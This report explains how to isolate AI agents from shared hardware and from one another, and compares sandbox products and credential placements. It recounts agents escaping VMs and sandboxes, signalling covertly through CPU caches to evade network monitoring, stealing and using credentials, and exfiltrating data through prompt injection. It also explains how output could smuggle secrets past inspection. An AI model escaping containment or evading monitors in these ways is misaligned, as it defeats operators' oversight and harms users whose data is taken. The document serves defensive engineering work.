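OpenAI's October result is the best evidence that agents can take useful measurements of shared hardware in a realistic setting, but it has two important limits. First, according to 机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), a Chinese news report, researchers specified the channel or supplied the method for sending messages in most of the tests. In one test, however, they gave the agents only a broad list of weaknesses, and the agents still communicated. Second, both sides were cooperating, so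 these were covert channels, which are usually much faster than side channels. DIGIT reports that OpenAI found most of the channels slow and difficult to exploit.

Even so, after this result operators can no longer argue that agents, though good at reading source code, have not shown they can handle noisy hardware from inside a sandbox. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* notes that messages sent through such a channel could also escape network monitoring.

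Past failures have also been a poor guide to what the next model can do. Anthropic's success rate in the Firefox test rose from under 1% with one model to 72.4% with a later one. Marchand and colleagues warn that failure at a given token budget does not rule out a vulnerability, because success on a single task need not rise smoothly with the budget. The same caution applies to side channels, where an attack may be useless until its measurements are reliable enough and then work repeatedly. 机器之心 reports that by October OpenAI was already using a newer model, GPT-6 Astra Cyber, in its tests.

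Bugs could also lose some of their advantage over side channels. Developers, including Wasmtime's maintainers, now use AI tools to find and fix flaws, which leaves agents with fewer easy routes. Side channels in the processor are harder to remove, and they may also better suit an agent trying to avoid detection. The bug-based attempts often crashed the sandbox or froze the host, whereas neither cloud provider's monitoring detected the L1TF Reloaded experiments.

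Researchers could run a direct test by placing a random value in one isolate, putting an agent's code in another isolate in the same process, and measuring how much of the value the agent recovers without using a software bug. Repeating the test with different clocks and defences would show which ones matter against an AI system. Until someone publishes such results, operators have to rely on results from human researchers, such as the attack on Cloudflare's live platform.

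## Choosing isolation layers for advanced models

An operator running an AI agent's code today has to choose an isolation boundary without a published test of whether language-level sandboxes hold against capable AI systems that use side channels. It helps to treat reading and signalling as separate dangers, because a boundary that keeps one tenant from reading another's secrets may still let the two exchange messages. A tenant here is any program that its neighbours have no reason to trust, such as a customer's code or one of several agents working on separate tasks.

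### What each boundary stops and what it costs

Some delays matter less for AI agents than for websites, because an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model that directs it. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare AI agents, estimates that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection. The model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so the connection delay adds at most 1% to that wait. Sequential file reads are about 20% to 40% slower. This slowdown hardly affects agents that mostly call remote services, but it could delay a coding agent that repeatedly compiles a large program.

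Start-up time matters most for short jobs. E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes for agents, starts a Firecracker microVM in under 200 milliseconds, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). That delay is negligible in an hour-long coding session, but an agent may also run Python code that finishes in 50 milliseconds. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and microVMs can be too heavy for a job that small. Sandlock confines an ordinary process using Linux kernel features that need no administrator rights, and its developers aim for start-up in under 10 milliseconds.

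Memory use is harder to reduce, because a sandbox occupies memory even while the agent waits. Cloudflare's economic case for isolates therefore remains relevant even when start-up times fall.

| Boundary around each tenant | What tenants still share | Can one read another's secrets? | Can they signal to each other? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-level sandbox | Process memory, kernel, processor | Yes, with a Spectre-class attack inside the process | Yes | A few milliseconds and a few megabytes |
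| Process | Kernel, processor | Only through a flaw in the processor or kernel | Yes | About eight times the processor time of isolates, in one test of small programs |
| Container | Kernel, processor | Through a flaw in the processor or kernel, or unsafe settings | Yes | Typically hundreds of milliseconds and hundreds of megabytes |
| User-space kernel | Part of the host's kernel, processor | Through a processor flaw or a bug in the sandbox software | Yes | Slower connections and file reads |
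| MicroVM | Hypervisor, host's kernel, processor | Through a flaw in the processor, hypervisor or host's kernel | Yes | Up to 200 milliseconds on one service, plus memory for a second kernel |
| Dedicated machine | Network, management systems | Only over the network or through a shared service | Only over the network or through a shared service | A whole machine, even when idle |
| Offline machine | Files that people carry in and out | Only if those files contain them | Only through those files | A whole machine, plus the work of moving and checking files |

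The last two rows assume one tenant per machine. Giving each tenant its own process makes its secrets much harder to read, but tenants can still signal to each other as long as they share hardware. Core scheduling and cache flushing narrow some of the channels they can use, but don't close the one through the largest cache. An operator mainly worried about agents coordinating through the hardware therefore gains little by replacing processes with microVMs.

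### Five products compared

Products that use the same kind of boundary can differ a lot. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products for running AI-written code, all with default settings on the same Linux server. They counted the kinds of system call that each product's isolation software made to the host during a data-analysis job. They also checked whether a sandboxed program could reach each of 14 kernel features that past attacks had exploited, and ran 28 checks for details that could identify the host, such as disk serial numbers.

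| Product | Boundary | Kinds of system call to the host | Risky features within reach, of 14 | Host details exposed, of 28 | Isolation software in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | MicroVM | 13 | 7 | 0 | Default for self-hosting unchanged for 399 days |
| Microsandbox | MicroVM | 25 | 11 | 0 | Updated every one to three months |
| Arrakis | MicroVM | 8 | 12 | 1 | Unchanged for at least 471 days |
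| gVisor | User-space kernel | 41 | 5 | 2 | Updated continuously |
| Daytona | Container | 62 | 11 | 10 | Up to date |

The microVMs made the fewest kinds of system call and the container made the most, as their designs suggest. The count of risky features gives a different order, in which gVisor ranks first and Arrakis last. Microsandbox and Daytona have the same score, but their scores aren't directly comparable. Microsandbox gives the code its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel is still inside a virtual machine, whereas Daytona's containers use the host's kernel directly.

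A program in a Daytona container can see the processor's microcode version, which together with the kernel version reveals which Spectre and Meltdown defences the host has. An agent could use that to choose a side-channel attack without much trial and error.

The last column may matter most in practice. The developers of the underlying isolation software usually released a fix on the day they disclosed a flaw, but the products didn't always include it. Arrakis lacked fixes for two serious flaws in its hypervisor. E2B's default self-hosted version lacked a fix for a possible escape, and outsiders cannot tell which version E2B's own cloud runs. Daytona, which has the weakest boundary of the five, was up to date. The agent in the Trail of Bits test escaped partly through flaws whose fixes had arrived late, so running an old version can cancel some of the advantage of a stronger design.

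Andronchik and Lokhmakov also looked at fuzzing, in which a program feeds software unusual inputs to find bugs. gVisor has a continuous public fuzzing programme, but the engines of the three microVM products do not. Microsandbox's engine had no published flaws, which Andronchik and Lokhmakov treat as missing evidence rather than a sign of safety.

The study assumes a single operator that runs untrusted code on its own machines, and it doesn't cover isolation between tenants or side channels in the processor. E2B's zero therefore shows only that the product hid the host's identity, and doesn't rule out memory reads by another tenant. The study doesn't combine its measurements into one score because operators will weigh them differently.

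### When nothing secret shares the process

Some engineers would still choose a language-level sandbox, provided that its process holds nothing worth stealing. A Spectre-class attack would then expose nothing of value, even if it exploited a form of processor prediction that nobody has discovered yet. The sandbox stays fast, and the operator can discard it after every task. Chrome offers some support for this view, since its developers removed the compiler's Spectre defences once other sites' secrets were in other processes.

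It is hard to keep secrets out of a process. A coding agent needs at least the code it is working on, and if two customers' agents share a process, each customer's code must be kept secret from the other. In practice, each process can therefore hold only one tenant, unless all the data is public. The process boundary then separates the tenants, and the language-level sandbox is an extra layer inside it.

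Software bugs are a separate problem from side channels, and the strongest models can already take over V8 through known bugs. An agent that takes over a process containing no secrets can still attack the kernel unless the operating system restricts that process, as it does for Chrome's renderers.

A language-level sandbox is enough for short jobs on public data or one owner's data, provided the process contains no credentials and runs under tight operating-system restrictions. A useful share of the small scripts that agents write meet these conditions. Agents that install packages and run compiled programs need more isolation than a language runtime can offer.

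### A microVM as the minimum

The usual argument for microVMs is that they limit how much of the host an agent can touch. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs, points out that an agent could reach the host's kernel only by first breaking the program that runs the virtual machine. AWS uses Firecracker microVMs for isolation in two of its services, and E2B and Vercel use them in the sandboxes they sell for agents. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system that gives each of an agent's jobs its own microVM, adds that Firecracker lets the host decide exactly which communication channels the guest gets.

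Many coding agents have much less protection than this. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents' source code, lists no sandbox for Aider, OpenClaw or Mistral Vibe as of July 2026. Claude Code has an operating-system sandbox that users can turn on. Hermes can send its commands to a container or a virtual machine elsewhere, but it adds no operating-system isolation when it runs them on the user's computer.

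It is less certain that a microVM is always more secure than a well-designed operating-system sandbox. *SideKernel* accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs but says the comparison between microVMs and Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, deserves its own study. Seatbelt shares the host's kernel, but it enforces detailed rules about what a program may do. Which is safer may depend on whether the attacker wants to exploit the kernel or only read the user's files.

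A microVM gives little protection against processor leaks such as L1TF Reloaded. In OpenAI's tests, agents escaped lightweight virtual machines by exploiting software bugs.

A microVM is still the most sensible starting point for an agent that can run any compiled program, though it may not be enough for the strongest models. Firecracker held in the one published test that compared it with an ordinary virtual machine, and the delay it adds is small next to the time a model takes to answer. Requiring a microVM for everything would be excessive, because a 50-millisecond script on public data gains little from a second kernel.

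### Separate hardware for the strongest models

Giving each tenant a separate processor and memory prevents undiscovered leaks in that hardware from carrying data between tenants. Software boundaries protect against hardware leaks only if the processor behaves as its designers describe, and researchers have found exceptions nearly every year since 2018. Separate hardware also limits the damage from an ordinary escape, since an agent that breaks out of its virtual machine reaches a computer with no other tenants.

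Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI's agents have exchanged messages between microVMs through the processor's cache. An operator who needs to keep two agents from communicating, for instance because one is checking the other's work, therefore has good reason to run them on different machines.

If a server can hold 100 agents in microVMs, giving each agent its own server multiplies the hardware bill by 100. It is cheaper to put agents working on the same task on one machine, since they may share information anyway, and to keep different tasks on different machines. This protects tasks from one another, but not agents within the same task.

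Taking the machine offline creates other problems. Someone has to carry in software updates, so the machine may fall behind on fixes. The agent's work also has to leave the machine. A one-megabyte file of finished code has room for more than 31,000 256-bit keys, so an agent could hide a great deal in a result that looks normal. Lampson would have called this output a legitimate channel. Separating the hardware doesn't close it, so people or other programs have to inspect what leaves.

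"Offline" can mean having no live internet connection or having no way to communicate at all. OpenAI uses it in the first sense to describe the environments in its new training setup. Virtual machines in such an environment may still share processors, so they may be able to signal to each other through a cache.

Dedicated machines are therefore worth the cost for a few tasks, such as testing a new model's hacking skills with its safeguards off or working with a developer's most valuable secrets. The cost is currently hard to justify for routine coding because nobody has reported an agent stealing a secret through a processor leak.

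### Network access and credentials

Others argue that the focus on the boundary is misplaced, because agents have mostly got out through connections that their operators allowed. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Matthew Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, collects several examples. In the Hugging Face incident, the package service was the agents' only permitted route to the network. The agents later used stolen credentials to search Hugging Face's internal messages. In September another OpenAI agent reached a remote chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and OpenAI paused some of its training.

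OpenAI's account of the incident shows how quickly such a route can reopen. After the package service crashed in early July, OpenAI's security team removed exposed credentials and then rebuilt the service. By 8 July agents had regained internet access. Two days later an agent found valid Hugging Face credentials exposed in public view.

In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that it gave agents internet access for a test of their hacking skills. In a small number of runs, the agents used it to act against real people outside the test. No choice of sandbox would have prevented this, because AISI had granted the access.

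Anthropic reports two more cases. In an exercise described in *How we contain Claude across products*, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code harmful instructions. In 24 of 25 attempts, Claude copied the employee's cloud credentials and sent them to an outside address. In the other case, a file with hidden instructions led Claude to upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. The sandbox allowed traffic to that service because the product couldn't work without it. Anthropic concluded that an operator who permits a destination also permits everything an agent can do there.

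None of these cases involved a side channel in a processor, so an operator with limited time should deal with network access and credentials first. The boundary still matters, because agents will have more reason to attack it as operators restrict network access. OpenAI's agents also exploited previously unknown flaws in the package service, so software isolation did fail, though not at the hypervisor.

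The test conditions were also unusual. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software in the same kind of test could reduce a model's tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

The two concerns also overlap, because the boundary partly determines whether an agent can get hold of a credential in the first place.

### A coding agent that needs an API key

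Suppose a coding agent has to publish its changes through a code-hosting service that identifies customers by a secret API key. The agent's scripts run in a language-level sandbox. The operator can keep the key outside the sandbox but in the same process, in another process on the same machine, or in a broker on another machine.

If the sandbox and the runtime share a process, the runtime can add the key to each request as it leaves the sandbox. Operators of Dynamic Workers can do this. The script then can't accidentally print the key or save it to a file, but a Spectre-class attack might still read the key from memory.

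A small helper program in another process holds the key and adds it to the requests, so a read inside the sandbox's process no longer reaches the key. The key also stays secret if the agent takes over the sandbox's whole process, as long as the operating system keeps that process away from the helper's memory and files. A takeover of the kernel would expose the key, and a processor leak between processes might expose it too. Putting the agent in a microVM and leaving the helper outside strengthens the boundary between them. *Tracekit Box* follows this principle by keeping credentials out of the sandbox while letting the agent use them.

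The agent sends its requests, without an API key, to a broker on another machine. The broker checks each request against a list of permitted actions, adds the key and passes the request on. An agent that takes over its whole host therefore won't find the key there.

| What goes wrong | Key in the same process | Key in another process | Key in a broker on another machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The script prints or saves everything it can normally see | Key is safe | Key is safe | Key is safe |
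| A Spectre-class attack reads the sandbox's process | Key is lost | Key is safe | Key is safe |
| The agent takes over the sandbox's process | Key is lost | Key is safe if the operating system holds | Key is safe |
| A processor leak exposes other processes | Key is lost | Key may be lost | Key is safe |
| The agent takes over the host | Key is lost | Key is lost | Key is safe |
| The agent takes over the broker | No broker to attack | No broker to attack | Key is lost |
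| The agent makes harmful requests that the rules permit | Harm occurs | Harm occurs | Harm occurs |

The bottom row is the same for all three placements. If the key allows its holder to delete the customer's code, the agent can request the deletion without learning the key. The operator has to prevent this by using a key with fewer rights or by having the broker refuse such requests. A limit on use also helps. If the account could spend $10,000 a day but the broker stops at $50, misuse through the broker costs at most $50 a day.

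The agent must also prove to the broker that it may make requests, usually with a temporary token. A side channel could reveal that token. The thief could then send requests through the broker until the token expired, but only requests the broker allows, and the API key would stay secret. Anthropic uses a similar arrangement in Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work. The user's credentials stay in the computer's password store, and the virtual machine gets a token with limited rights for a single session, which Anthropic can cancel separately.

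A broker adds software that the agent can attack. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents took over the package service, which was also a go-between with more access than they had. The operator should therefore keep the broker small, give it no other duties and let it contact only the services it needs. A separate broker is the best of the three placements for a key that can do serious damage, but another process is usually enough for a key that can only read public data.

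### What developers and governments do

Anthropic chooses the isolation layer for each product. On claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and files last for one session. Claude Code runs on the user's own computer and relies on the operating system's sandbox, while Claude Cowork uses a full virtual machine. The choice depends partly on how well the user can supervise Claude. Programmers can usually judge whether a command is safe, but Anthropic doesn't expect that of other office workers. Even programmers became careless, approving about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. The operating-system sandbox cut these requests by 84%.

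Anthropic reports that Claude models have also escaped a sandbox to finish a task, so an operator can't assume that only an agent told to hack will try to escape. It says its hypervisors, gVisor and system-call filters have been dependable, but a network filter it wrote itself failed. That failure is a useful warning against home-made security software. The report is now slightly weaker evidence that gVisor is dependable, because OpenAI's October tests led to fixes in gVisor.

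Strong isolation also made Anthropic's Cowork harder to oversee. Companies' security software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine, and administrators had to collect event logs afterwards instead of watching live. The post doesn't discuss hardware side channels, although it lists protecting tenants from each other as one of the aims for claude.ai.

OpenAI tightened its rules after the Hugging Face incident. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires stronger sandboxes for any work that runs code written by a model, and for software that a model's output could compromise. OpenAI designed its network controls so that breaking into one service shouldn't be enough to reach the internet, removed some shared services, and reduced permanent access rights. The strictest rules apply to the Astra models and to all work on hacking skills.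 The Peak's *We read the OpenAI-Hugging Face technical report* adds that OpenAI now runs its sandboxes inside microVMs.

OpenAI reports that these measures came at great cost and delayed its research, and estimates that monitoring alone takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The company continued to add monitoring in the autumn. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), monitoring now covers all internal use of models with tools, because the July incident showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

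OpenAI's August rules don't mention hardware side channels. Its report on the incident uses the term "side channels" for notes that agents left each other in shared services, which are unrelated to the processor. By October the company was directly testing communication through shared hardware, which is the clearest sign that a leading developer treats hardware as part of the boundary it has to defend.

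AISI runs commands from the models it tests in sandboxes. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes the aim as limiting a model's access to outside systems. After the incident in its own tests, AISI paused its riskiest evaluations. It then tightened internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered its test design, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. By 1 October it could resume most of the work. Its researchers had left hardware side channels out of their container benchmark for practical reasons.

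The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November 2026. The guide is for organisations that test AI systems' hacking skills, not for those that run agents in everyday use. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Its key actions include working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access, rehearsing an emergency shutdown, and learning from incidents.

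The list also recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. Short lifetimes help against slow side channels, but not against one as fast as the later attack on Cloudflare's platform. An operator who runs multiple tenants in one process therefore also needs to move the credential out of that process.
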